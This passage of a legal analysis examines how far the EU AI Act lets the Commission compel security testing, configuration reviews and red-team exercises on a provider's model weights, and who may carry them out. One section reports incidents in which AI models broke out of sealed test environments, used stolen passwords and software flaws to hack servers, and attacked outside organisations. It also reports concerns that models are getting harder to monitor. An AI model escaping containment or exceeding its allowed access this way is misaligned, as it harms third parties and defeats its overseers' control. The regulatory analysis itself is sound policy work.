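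Cloud companies that serve European banks in this way have therefore had to accept such terms, which weakens the suggestion that hosting companies could never tolerate them. A large AI provider could negotiate similar ones. The Commission might even argue that a provider cannot protect its weights adequately if its contract prevents anyone from testing that protection. But the AI Act does not require these clauses, and a provider with an ordinary cloud contract cannot give permission on the hosting company's behalf.

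BSA considered the problem most acute for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Thousands of independent companies may host such a model after its provider has stopped. This matters little for theft, since the weights are already public, and the independent hosts are generally not the model's provider, so they do not have the security duty in Article 55. The official download may still need testing, because an attacker could replace it with a tampered version. If the provider distributes the model through someone else's repository, it can authorise testers to attack its own account there but not the repository itself.

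### Acting on servers in the United States

Under international law, a public authority such as the Commission may not carry out enforcement on another state's territory without that state's consent, even if the provider and the data centre have given permission. The Commission can give orders to US companies that offer models in the EU and fine them if they refuse, but it would need US consent to send its own officials into a data centre in Virginia.

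DORA again has an express rule. It places the most important technology suppliers under a "Lead Overseer", one of the EU's financial supervisory authorities. Article 36, reproduced in Advisera's *Article 36*, lets the Lead Overseer use certain powers at a supplier's premises outside the EU only if it cannot achieve its aims through the supplier's EU subsidiary or at premises in the EU. A recital reproduced in *Preamble 81 To 90, Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)* adds that the supplier must consent and that the authorities of the country concerned must have been informed and not objected.

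DORA expressly provides for work abroad but still requires consent. The AI Act has no equivalent provision. This does not prevent a visit that everyone agrees to, but it makes it hard to argue that Article 92 implicitly allows a compulsory one.

The legal position of a remote test is less clear, because governments disagree about whether officials who reach a foreign server over the internet are acting on foreign territory. The objection that they are is weak when the provider has given the evaluators an account and they only read settings, since this resembles a company sending documents to a regulator. It is stronger when officials in Brussels exploit flaws in machines in the US. The provider's consent would make a diplomatic complaint less likely, but a company cannot waive the rights of the US government. The Commission would be wise to inform the US authorities beforehand.

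### Inspections of AI systems under Article 75

The Commission does have express powers of inspection elsewhere in the Act. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (Cuatrecasas, 2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus was published as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The Omnibus rewrote Article 75 and added Article 75a, which both concern AI systems, such as chatbots, rather than the models inside them.

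Under the text published by the Council of the EU (2026), only the AI Office may supervise AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group develops both. There are exceptions for areas such as law enforcement, finance and the administration of justice. The AI Office also supervises AI systems that are, or form part of, very large online platforms and search engines. If the fictional provider sells a chatbot that runs on its own model, the chatbot would normally fall under this article.

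The AI Office already had some power of inspection. The earlier wording, shown in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75*, gave it the powers of a market surveillance authority (a national body that checks products for sale) over systems and models from the same provider. Article 75a now spells out what inspectors may do and adds safeguards.

Inspectors may enter business premises, examine and copy data on any medium, question staff and seal rooms or records. If a company obstructs the inspectors, national authorities must help them, using the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's approval for an on-site inspection, the AI Office must apply for it, and the judge checks that the coercive measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive. A company that refuses to submit to an inspection can face daily penalty payments of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

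These powers would be useful for a configuration review. Inspectors could question engineers on the spot, which they cannot do under the implementing regulation, and could look at the access list before anyone had time to change it. However, the powers apply only to premises "located in the Union", so they do not cover the fictional provider's data centre. Inspectors might still be able to examine some of the same data on screens at its Dublin office.

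It is harder to connect an inspection with the protection of the weights. The AI Office inspects to enforce obligations for AI systems, while Article 55(1)(d) applies to models. Article 15 does require cybersecurity for systems, but only for high-risk ones, such as certain tools for selecting job applicants. The Omnibus postponed that requirement to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those connected with regulated products. An ordinary chatbot mainly has to meet transparency rules and avoid prohibited uses, and neither obligation gives inspectors a good reason to ask who can decrypt the weights.

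The legal position could change once the high-risk rules apply. Suppose the fictional provider sells a recruitment tool built on its model. Article 15 requires protection against several kinds of attack, including attacks on confidentiality, so inspectors could reasonably examine the servers that run the tool, which may also hold the model's weights.

Article 75a(8) allows the AI Office to use the information it collects "only for the purpose of this Regulation". The security duty for models is in the same regulation, so evidence from an inspection of the recruitment tool could probably support a case under Article 55. The Court of Justice took a similar approach to competition inspections in *Dow Benelux* (case 85/87), holding that the Commission could not use what it found for a purpose unrelated to the inspection, but could open a new inquiry into something it came across by chance. The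 BAILII copy of the judgment also repeats the legal-basis rule from *Hoechst* word for word.

The Commission could not use an inspection of a chatbot as a pretext for searching the systems that store the model's weights. In *Deutsche Bahn* (2015), the Court annulled later inspection decisions because the Commission had told its inspectors in advance about a separate suspicion that the first decision did not cover.

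The powers to enter, examine, copy, question and seal do not provide a basis for a penetration test, because they do not include exploiting software flaws. The general powers that Article 75a takes from EU product law include buying samples of a product and reverse-engineering them. The AI Office could therefore buy a subscription to the chatbot and study how it works, but a subscription does not entitle a customer to break into the supplier's servers. Recital 33 of the Omnibus also forbids the AI Office to use a general power to get round the limits on a related specified power, such as inspection.

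The Omnibus strengthens the argument from contrast. In July 2026 the legislature wrote a detailed list of intrusive powers for AI systems, with safeguards, but left Article 92 unchanged. The Commission can reply that the Omnibus was mainly meant to simplify the rules for systems, so the legislature may not have reconsidered models. That plausibly explains why Article 92 lacks a power to inspect or attack, but it does not create one.

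### What this means for the last two requests

The penetration test and the red-team exercise each combine several activities, which need permission from different people:

| Activity | Permission needed | Can the Commission compel it? |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to open files with an engineer's account that the provider has supplied | Provider | Probably, if the account could lead to the weights |
| Exploiting flaws in the provider's own accounts and software | Provider, in writing | Probably not |
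| Attacking shared parts of the rented data centre | Data centre's owner as well as the provider | No |
| Deceiving the provider's employees | Provider, within the limits of employment and data protection law | Almost certainly not |
| Entering the US data centre | Provider and owner, with no objection from US authorities | No |

The Commission probably cannot order the penetration test of the live system. Article 92 does not clearly require the provider to submit to an attack, and given the case law since *Hoechst*, a court is unlikely to infer such an intrusive duty from general words. A more limited test, in which testers start from a supplied account, try to reach a dummy file and stay within the machines the provider rents, would be more proportionate but would still need the provider's permission.

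With that permission, the test is lawful for the parts that the provider controls. The provider may have good reason to agree, since it can negotiate the limits of the test and a successful defence would be better evidence of compliance than written policies.

The red-team exercise has even less legal support, mainly because most of what it tests falls outside even the middle reading of "the general-purpose AI model concerned". Secrecy is a smaller, manageable problem. A request for access must state its purpose, so the Commission cannot keep the exercise secret from everyone at the company, but only the defenders have to be unaware of the attack, as in tests under TIBER-EU.

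The provider also cannot consent to everything on behalf of its staff. With the provider's agreement, a red team could send a fake login page to an engineer's work email address. But the provider cannot authorise the team to break into the engineer's personal phone, even though a real thief might start there.

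## How a demand for security testing would proceed and how a provider could resist it

The Commission probably cannot compel a penetration test, so a contested demand is more likely to concern the configuration review. If the Commission wants to know who can decrypt the fictional provider's weights, it has to take several steps before it can order the provider to show this.

### From a question to an access decision

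The Commission begins with a request for information under Article 91. It asks how many people can decrypt the weights, how the provider knows this and when someone last checked. The provider replies that 12 employees can, and attaches its access policy but not the list of accounts.

To evaluate compliance under Article 92(1)(a), the Commission must then conclude that this information is insufficient. The Act does not define "insufficient" or require a separate decision on it, so the Commission would explain its conclusion when it orders access. A missing or contradictory answer is clearly insufficient, but it is less clear whether a complete and plausible answer is insufficient because the Commission cannot verify it. The provider could object that if every unverified answer were insufficient, the condition would almost always be met. The Commission would do better to find a specific gap,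 such as an old test report that mentions 40 accounts, and ask about it before going further.

The condition refers to information gathered under Article 91. Documents the provider volunteers do not meet it on their own, so the Commission must have sent at least one formal request.

Next, the Commission must consult the AI Board, which is made up of member-state representatives. The Board can advise against an evaluation but cannot veto it, though consulting it may take time. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Board met on 18 November 2026 and expects to meet again in early March. Unless members can give their views in writing between meetings, a demand ready in December would have to wait about three months.

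The Commission can then choose to open a structured dialogue. The provider has good reason to welcome one, because it can offer to show the account list on a screen and perhaps avoid a formal order.

If the dialogue fails or the Commission skips it, the Commission adopts an access decision. Article 92(4) requires the decision to give reasons and set a deadline. A well-drafted decision in this case would also name the security duty in Article 55(1)(d), identify the weight store and the key-management system, and ask for read-only accounts or a complete export of the settings. The Commission's implementing regulation sets no minimum period for giving access, but the Commission must consider the facts and everyone's interests when it chooses a deadline.

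An investigation of systemic risk under Article 92(1)(b) needs fewer steps:

| Step | Checking compliance, 92(1)(a) | Investigating systemic risk, 92(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Required | Optional |
| Conclusion that the information is insufficient | Required | Not required |
| Consultation of the Board | Required | Required |
| Structured dialogue | Optional | Optional |
| Reasoned access decision with a deadline | Required to compel access | Required to compel access |

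The shorter route would suit an emergency, for example if a whistleblower reported that a contractor was copying the weights. But the Commission would have to connect the theft to a systemic risk, and the provider could more easily argue that a simple question would have been enough.

### What "strictly necessary" means

Article 78(2) of the Act allows authorities to request only data that is "strictly necessary" for exercising their powers. EU courts usually ask whether something less intrusive would have served the purpose equally well. The purpose here is to find out who can decrypt the weights, so the Commission needs the list of accounts and their permissions, but not the salaries and home addresses that may be in the same staff directory.

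The need for other details is less clear. The provider might offer a list with job titles instead of names, which would protect its employees' privacy. However, evaluators could not use such a list to check whether any accounts belonged to people who had left the company. If that check is part of the purpose, the names are strictly necessary.

Under the test, an export of the settings is also preferable to a login, as long as the Commission can confirm that the export is complete.

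CCIA Europe reads Article 78(2) together with Article 92(1)(a) and concludes that access to a model is "only a measure of last resort". This is only partly right, because a necessity test compares methods that would work and does not oblige the Commission to try every milder one first. The Act requires one milder step, a request for information, for a compliance check and none for a systemic-risk investigation. Access is not the last step in the procedure either, since fines and orders to restrict or withdraw a model can follow. CCIA Europe's argument is stronger for the most intrusive kinds of access. The Commission could hardly justify demanding the weights themselves if it only wanted a list of the people who can open them.

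### How far the Commission has gone

The Commission received its enforcement powers just after two serious security incidents. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, had broken out of a sealed testing environment. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the models used stolen passwords and previously unknown software flaws to hack into servers at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). By 31 July the Commission was in talks with both companies, according to the Reuters report *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo).

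The Commission sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, its technology chief, told Euractiv that they went to some developers of the most advanced models (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Others did not receive one because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. She said the EU wanted to be sure that developers had good cybersecurity and physical protection for their models, and that the main question was how they stop people or AI from stealing the model. The Commission also asked about access for outside evaluators, how developers respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of released models.

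The Commission has already taken the first step towards a compliance evaluation by using Article 91 to ask about the security duty. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a "simple request" but must not give misleading answers. Euractiv describes a similar procedure under the AI Act, in which the Commission can impose a fine only after repeating an unanswered request. But Article 101 makes no such distinction, so a provider would be unwise to ignore the first request.

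Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission was demanding information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient. On the same day, the scientific panel held a special meeting on models that escape their developers' control (European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page). Constantin reports that Virkkunen told the panel the security questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. In a speech in Dublin five days later, she said the Commission would "take all necessary steps" to make companies follow the rules (Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026)).

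In November the Commission asked both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Uuk's newsletter describes these questions and an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The letter urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. It also argued that the EU should build the capacity to verify what providers say about themselves.

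The Commission does not seem to have ordered either company to give it access. In early December, a spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Stanciuc adds that the reported formal proceedings could slip to January. Those proceedings would be a step towards a fine and do not require an evaluation first. The spokesperson's statement does not cover other providers, and Article 92 does not require the Commission to announce an access decision.

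Although the incidents involved models escaping and the configuration review concerns theft by intruders, the controls overlap, because a model that can reach the internet and use stolen passwords might also be able to copy its own weights. If the Act covers testing before release, an evaluation of how OpenAI or Anthropic contains its models could therefore easily extend to how the company protects them from theft.

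### What providers have offered so far

The most public argument over access has been about using models, not inspecting their security. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* describes an OpenAI offer meant to help Europe defend its institutions and infrastructure. The Commission was also pressing Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. A spokesperson said the Commission would make sure to get access, if needed, once its powers began in August. Officials planned to visit San Francisco in May to ask for the model (Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026)). Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* adds that Anthropic has offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access.

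These offers are weak evidence of how either company would respond to an order to show who can decrypt its weights. Letting officials use a model gives them roughly what a customer gets, while complying with such an order would mean opening a key-management system that the company normally hides from everyone outside.

The Commission also cannot count on the US government to press a reluctant provider. Uuk cites a *Financial Times* report that the EU had so far failed to persuade President Trump to support a global agreement on AI.

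### Whether access makes the model less safe

BSA objects that compelled access to weights contradicts the duty to guard them. It also objects that anyone with the weights could retrain the model and use it for something else, and that the weights are trade secrets under EU law.

Giving evaluators access conflicts with the security duty less than it seems to, because the duty is about unauthorised access and a lawful access decision authorises the evaluators. EU trade secrets law likewise treats obtaining a secret as lawful where EU law requires or allows it. Access still creates a practical risk, because each additional person with access has a password that a thief could steal. If three evaluators could decrypt the weights, the number of people able to do so would rise from 12 to 15. A configuration review would leave it at 12, because the evaluators would only need to see the list of those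 people. The objection is therefore much stronger against evaluations that need the weights themselves.

A more serious worry is that the findings could help an attacker. A good review would record where the provider keeps each copy of the weights, which accounts can open them and which alarms do not work. If the Commission stored the report on its own network, a spy who could not break into the provider's network might find the Commission's easier. CCIA Europe complained that the draft regulation lacked a strong cybersecurity provision for the Commission and its experts, and asked for strict rules on deleting data when an expert's contract ends.

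The final regulation gives some support to this worry. Providers must normally send documents, including source code, by digital means. If the Commission later brings a case against another company and the report is in the file, that company's outside lawyers and technical experts may be able to read it without redactions. They must sign confidentiality terms, and the Commission can refuse access to a document in exceptional circumstances where the likely harm is too great. But a provider may lose protection for its secrets if it does not mark them and justify keeping them confidential when asked. The regulation also treats a document as not received if it contains "viruses, malware or other threats", so a test report with a working attack program attached might not count as delivered.

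The Commission can reduce the danger by recording less detail. To decide whether protection is adequate, it may only need to record that several accounts lacked two-factor authentication, without naming the accounts or servers. The detailed notes could stay with the provider. The Commission could also wait to circulate a report until the provider has fixed the flaws, because a list of them then loses most of its value to a thief. A description of how the system fits together stays useful for longer, so it deserves more protection.

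Refusing the review is also risky, because a thief may find the flaw first. Suppose, using invented figures, that a review would reduce the yearly chance of theft from 5% to 4%. The review would be worthwhile if leaks from it added less than one percentage point to that chance, so the answer depends on how carefully the Commission handles its findings.

BSA also fears that less trustworthy governments would cite the EU's access as a precedent. Some would demand access without one, but the precedent would make refusing more awkward, because a provider could no longer say that it never gives any government this kind of access.

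The risk of setting a precedent depends a lot on what the EU asks for. If evaluators took a copy of the weights to Brussels, other governments could ask for a copy too. But if they read a list of accounts at the provider's office, under a published law and with a right to go to court, the provider could insist on the same conditions elsewhere. The risk of precedent is therefore a better reason to limit access than to refuse it.

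### Secure environments under the provider's control

As alternatives to handing over the weights, BSA proposes API access with a record of what evaluators do, testing protocols that both sides agree on, and secure environments in which the developer keeps custody. It notes that, for outside evaluators, the Code of Practice accepts API access, testing on the provider's premises, or secure hardware. BSA believes the AI Office could fully achieve its objectives this way.

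That may be true of many tests of a model's behaviour, but for security testing only the secure environment would help much. The fictional provider could set aside a room in its Dublin office with computers whose only internet connection is a read-only link to the weight store and the key-management system in the US. Evaluators would run their own searches while an employee watched, and would leave with only notes that both sides had checked for passwords and server addresses.

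The provider chooses which systems the room is connected to, so it could get a better result than it deserved by connecting the main weight store but leaving out an old backup. The evaluators could ask for the company's complete register of machines and choose for themselves which ones to examine. They could also compare the account list with records that are harder to alter in advance, such as a year of login logs.

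The implementing regulation can accommodate a supervised room, because the Commission sets the conditions of access and such a room need not materially impede the evaluation. The Commission should be able to accept one for a configuration review, and a provider that offered it early would look much more reasonable in any later dispute.

### Delay and partial access

A provider that dislikes an access decision may try to delay it. The provider can ask for more time before the deadline passes, but it must give reasons, and the Commission can refuse if an extension would harm the investigation. The provider must also give access "without undue delay", so it cannot wait until the last day if it could have acted sooner. If the Commission appoints an independent expert, the provider can object to the choice of expert, but nothing in the regulation pauses the deadline while the Commission considers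 the objection.

Delay will not help a provider escape a fine. The Commission has five years to impose one, and that period restarts whenever the Commission requests information or access, or invites the provider to a dialogue. The limit is ten years in total, not counting time spent in court.

But delay can change what the evaluators find. In six weeks, the fictional provider could cut the number of accounts from 400 to 12 and repair a broken alarm. The weights would be safer, which is the purpose of the security duty, but the Commission would find it harder to prove an earlier infringement, and the fixes might not last. The Commission can limit the effect of delay by also asking for login records and old settings.

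Partial access is a more promising tactic, because the Commission's powers are clearer for some systems than for others. The fictional provider might give access to the weight store but withhold the key-management code, explaining in writing that the code is not part of the model. To fine the provider, the Commission would have to show that it was entitled to the code and needed it for the evaluation. Partial access would not help a provider that withheld something the Commission can plainly demand, such as the account list.

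### Going to court

Under Article 263 of the TFEU, a provider can ask the EU's General Court to annul an access decision addressed to it. It has two months from receiving the decision, plus ten days that the court's rules add for distance. It could argue that the Commission failed to consult the Board, gave inadequate reasons, demanded more than was necessary or had no power to examine the system.

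An order that nobody challenges within the two-month limit becomes final. A provider that refused to comply and waited for a fine could then challenge the fine, including its size, but would normally be too late to argue that the order itself was unlawful.

A provider that challenges the order in court must still give access while the case continues, unless the court temporarily suspends the order. The case can easily take more than a year. To get a suspension, the provider must show that it has a serious case, that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm, and that its interests outweigh the public interest in the evaluation. Secrecy helps the provider show irreparable harm, because a later ruling cannot undo the disclosure of confidential information to officials.

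A dispute between Facebook and the Commission suggests how a court might handle this. In a competition investigation, the Commission ordered Facebook to produce a large set of internal documents, some of which contained sensitive personal information. In October 2020, the President of the General Court partly suspended the order until the two sides had a procedure that let a few Commission officials examine the sensitive documents in a virtual data room with Facebook's lawyers present. The court rejected Facebook's main challenge in 2023. A judge reviewing an order to open a weight store could similarly let the evaluation continue in a supervised environment.

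A provider can no longer directly challenge the implementing regulation. The time limit was two months, which under the court's rules started 14 days after publication on 21 July 2026 and was extended by ten days for distance, so it ended on 14 October. Most providers would probably have failed anyway. A company can directly challenge a general regulation only if the regulation affects it individually, or affects it directly without further implementing measures. The rules on access affect a provider only once the Commission addresses an access decision to it, and that decision is an implementing measure.

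Article 277 of the TFEU also lets a provider raise the same arguments when it challenges an access decision. The provider can plead that the regulation behind the decision is unlawful, even after the deadline for challenging the regulation itself has passed. For example, the fictional provider could argue that the item on hosting infrastructure goes beyond the Act. If the court agreed, it would refuse to apply that item in the case and could annul the decision. The regulation would formally stay in force, but the Commission would find it hard to keep using the item against other providers.

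The Commission also has reasons to avoid a trial. If it lost, it might be barred from examining anything around a model in any evaluation. It may therefore choose a modest, well-reasoned demand, such as the configuration review, for its first contested case and leave more doubtful requests for later.

### What a refusal can cost

If the fictional provider has a turnover of €10 billion, it risks a fine of up to €300 million, or 3% of turnover, for refusing access. The alternative ceiling of €15 million applies only to providers with a turnover below €500 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must let the provider respond to its preliminary findings in a written reply of up to 50 pages. BSA wanted a right to an oral hearing and an independent hearing officer, but the final regulation includes neither.

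A provider that refuses on its lawyers' advice still acts intentionally. In *Schenker* (2013), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that mistaken legal advice does not protect a company from a fine. However, an honest dispute about an unclear law could justify a smaller fine.

The Commission probably cannot also impose periodic penalty payments, which grow each day until a company complies. The implementing regulation mentions them several times in its rules on limitation periods, but Article 101 of the Act, on which those rules depend, provides only for fines. The daily penalties in Article 75a concern inspections of AI systems, not access to models. The Commission cannot create a new penalty by mentioning it in a rule about deadlines, and the references may be left over from another EU law. Without daily penalties, a rich provider could pay one fine and keep refusing access. The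 Commission would probably respond with a new access decision and, if the provider refused again, a new fine.

The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. The Commission can do this only if there is an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. CCIA Europe objected that EU law grants this power for AI systems but not for models, and that the draft gave providers no right to be heard. The Commission kept the power and did not add a hearing.

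CCIA Europe's objection is strong. The Commission adopted the regulation under two provisions of the Act, which let it set detailed rules for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to a fine. A ban imposed before any proceedings begin is hard to justify under either. The EU's laws on digital services and digital markets each give the Commission interim powers in the main text, which suggests that the legislature writes such powers into the law when it intends to grant them. A refusal to open the weight store would also rarely be urgent enough by itself to justify such a ban.

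Blocking the evaluation could also protect a provider from an order to improve its security, since Article 93 normally requires an evaluation first. The Commission could still restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. But withdrawal would not protect weights stored in a US data centre, and the provider might argue that its security duty ended when the model left the market. The threat of restriction or withdrawal is useful mainly because the provider wants to keep its European customers.

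For these reasons, both sides may prefer to settle. Under Article 93, if a provider commits to mitigating a systemic risk, the Commission can make the commitments legally binding and close the matter. The fictional provider could promise to let fewer accounts decrypt the weights and to have an outside firm test the weight store every year, with a summary for the AI Office. The Commission would then get a penetration test that it probably could not have ordered. If the provider broke its promise, the Commission could reopen any proceedings it had closed.

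## Who would carry out the testing

Evaluators who examine the fictional provider's weight store may learn how to steal the weights, so both the provider and the Commission care who they are. Under Article 92, AI Office staff can carry out the evaluation, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do it. Providers also hire their own outside evaluators, often to follow the Code of Practice. Those evaluators have an agreement with the provider, and the rules for the Commission's experts do not apply to them.

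### Who the Commission can appoint

The Commission's experts must meet the criteria that Article 68(2) of the Act sets for members of the scientific panel. They must have particular expertise in AI, be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively.

Articles 3 and 4 of the European Commission's implementing regulation list factors the Commission must consider when judging an expert's independence. It must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, any earlier appointments as an evaluator for the Commission, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. The Commission weighs these factors, so a recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert.

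Experts must also declare their interests. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which set up the scientific panel, defines these as anything that could compromise an expert's independence or reasonably appear to, including the circumstances of close family members.

Experts must keep what they learn confidential and secure. The regulation also binds them to Article 339 of the TFEU, which requires EU officials to maintain professional secrecy even after they leave their posts. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess whether the expert has information security protocols or "has access to" them. The second option might allow a lone academic to work on a university's or the Commission's systems.

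The Commission can find experts through a public call for expressions of interest and keep a standing list of them, from which it can choose without another selection procedure. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or hire a firm through ordinary EU procurement. A standing list would probably be the fastest way to engage a security firm, but the Commission would have to check the firm's contracts again before each evaluation, because the firm may have taken on an AI company as a client after joining the list.

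### Whether penetration testers qualify

Article 68(2) requires expertise in AI, but a penetration tester may know a great deal about cloud accounts and encryption keys and nothing about AI. DORA, by contrast, requires the people who test banks to have expertise in penetration testing.

The Commission has interpreted the AI criterion broadly for the scientific panel. Its 2025 implementing regulation accepts expertise related to AI or its impacts, or "otherwise relevant to the effective enforcement" of the Act. Someone who can judge whether stored model weights are secure would fit the last category. An implementing regulation cannot loosen a criterion in the Act, so a provider could still object. But Article 92(2) applies the panel's criteria to outside experts, so the Commission can argue that they mean the same thing for both.

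It would be safer to appoint an organisation that employs both AI researchers and penetration testers. The implementing regulation seems to allow this, because it refers to shared ownership and management, which would be odd if every expert had to be an individual. Testers need some knowledge of AI anyway. A tester who does not know that training runs regularly save copies of the weights might test the main store thoroughly but overlook dozens of nearly finished copies elsewhere.

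The rules do not prevent the Commission from appointing an AI researcher with no security experience to run a penetration test. Uuk asked for criteria on experts' technical skills, including familiarity with red-teaming and adversarial testing, but the final regulation contains none. The Commission can still ask for security experience in its call or tender.

### Firms that already work for providers

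Security firms that know how to protect model weights have often learned how by working for AI companies. Suppose a firm tested the fictional provider's network in March. If the Commission hired the same firm for an evaluation in October, the firm would be checking its own work and would have a reason not to find an open account it had missed in March, so the Commission should choose someone else.

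If the firm worked for a competitor in March, it might favour that client by being harsh on a rival. The Commission must consider that contract too, but could reasonably appoint the firm if the job was small and is over. Work for a government, such as SpecterOps's work on the Zero Energy network for AISI, does not tie a firm to a provider.

Read literally, the independence criterion would exclude almost everyone. It requires independence from providers of any AI system, including Microsoft and Google, and many security firms pay one of them for email or cloud storage. A firm that sells its own AI-based vulnerability scanner is itself a provider, so it could never meet the criterion. The panel's rules avoid this result by ruling out only contracts that could affect a member's independence. The Commission would need to read Article 68(2) the same way for security firms.

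Testers who use AI agents face a related problem. The Zero Energy results suggest that agents make testing much cheaper, but an agent that runs on a commercial model sends its findings to the company that hosts the model, which could be the fictional provider's main competitor. Testers could instead run an openly available model on their own computers, though a weaker model might find less.

### How long a past job should count

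Uuk considered the independence rules in the Commission's draft weaker than those of comparable EU agencies. The European Medicines Agency restricts experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the past three years. The European Food Safety Authority requires experts to declare investments, consultancy, research funding and other interests from the past five years. The Commission's draft covered the past 12 months and focused on formal contracts, apart from shared ownership, staff and resources. Uuk pointed out that these rules could miss research funding, computing access and seats on advisory boards.

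But Uuk also recognised that few people are qualified to evaluate advanced models and that many of them work for the companies that make them. The Future of Life Institute therefore proposed a transition period until 2 August 2028, during which past ties would not count, followed by stricter rules. The table applies the final regulation and this proposal to people who might evaluate the fictional provider:

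| Candidate | Final regulation | Proposal until 2 August 2028 | Proposal afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left the fictional provider six months ago | Commission must weigh the tie | No restriction | Excluded |
| Left a competitor six months ago | Commission must weigh the tie | No restriction | Excluded |
| Left the fictional provider two years ago | Commission may weigh the tie | No restriction | Commission weighs the tie |
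| Left a competitor two years ago | Commission may weigh the tie | No restriction | Tie does not count |
| Still works for a competitor | Almost certainly excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

The transition period makes more sense for tests of a model's behaviour than for security reviews. A former engineer of the fictional provider might know about a forgotten backup that no outsider would find, but might also have designed the access rules under review. Evaluators could interview the engineer without putting them in charge of the review.

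The final regulation requires declarations of interest, which Uuk said the draft lacked, and lets the Commission end an appointment if an expert's independence comes into serious doubt. It has no transition period and does not include Uuk's proposal to bar experts from joining a provider for 12 months after their appointment. That omission is significant because an evaluator who hopes for a well-paid job at the provider has a reason to write a lenient report. The Commission must publish panel members' declarations, but the regulation does not require outside experts' declarations to be public.

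### One expert inside several competitors

CCIA Europe objected that the draft let one expert evaluate several competing providers, which could leak trade secrets or lead to uniform advice that makes them all vulnerable. The final regulation still allows this arrangement. Uniform advice is a security risk. If one firm persuades five providers to adopt the same key-management product, a single flaw in it could expose all five companies' weights. The firm's own files would also become an attractive target for attackers.

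However, an expert who has seen several weight stores can better judge any one of them. Article 55 does not define adequate protection, so someone who has only seen the fictional provider has little basis for deciding whether 12 accounts with access to the weights is a lot. The Commission could require a firm to use separate teams and keep each provider's records apart, instead of banning repeat evaluators.

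The final regulation partly meets CCIA Europe's request on deletion. CCIA Europe wanted experts to delete data when their contracts end, which is easy to check. The regulation instead applies Article 78(2) of the Act to experts. That provision requires authorities to protect the data they obtain and delete it once they no longer need it, so an expert might keep notes for years in case the provider goes to court. It would be better for the expert to hand the notes to the Commission and delete every other copy. The duty of secrecy still matters after deletion, because an expert may remember details such as the layout of a weight store.

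CCIA Europe also wanted the Commission to verify that experts have security protocols, since the draft only required it to take them into account. The final text requires the Commission to "take into account and assess" them but sets no minimum standard. A signatory of the Code must protect its weights against ten professionals with €1 million to spend. The signatory could reasonably object if its evaluators stored a list of its weaknesses on a network that such a group could easily break into.

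The fictional provider can submit "reasoned observations" if it thinks an expert does not meet the criteria. It may know of something the Commission does not, such as a past lawsuit between it and the expert. But the Commission can end an appointment on this ground only if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert falls short, and even then it "may" do so but does not have to. The observations also cover only the criteria in the Act, and an expert who evaluated a competitor for the Commission last month may still meet all of them.

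### The AI Office's staff and the scientific panel

AI Office staff are subject to the EU's general staff rules, not the rules for outside experts. Before the enforcement powers began, technology chief Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of that unit had technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity", according to Agence Europe. The cybersecurity agency ENISA also supports the Commission department that contains the AI Office.

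Press reports from the summer give other figures. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people. A few days later, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The reports may count different groups, so adding the numbers together would be a mistake.

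The EU AI Office has had difficulty recruiting. Transformer's undated article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the Office had not yet hired a head of its safety unit or a lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's post had closed the previous December. Recent job advertisements offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than $1 million.

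These numbers are probably enough for a configuration review, which might take a few people with security experience several weeks. A penetration test is harder to staff, because someone who has spent years analysing security policy or testing models' hacking ability may never have broken into a company's network. The Office could train its own team, but testers need regular practice, and the Commission may order few such tests. It would be more sensible to hire a firm when a provider agrees to a penetration test.

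The scientific panel can provide advice more quickly than it can provide testers. Its members serve in a personal capacity and may not delegate their responsibilities under the panel's rules, so a professor on the panel could not accept an appointment and pass it to a security company. A member could help plan a configuration review or judge its results. At the panel's second regular meeting, on 23 November 2026, members discussed the scope of their first work on evaluations and cyber risk. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, they had also contributed questions for the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that escaped containment.

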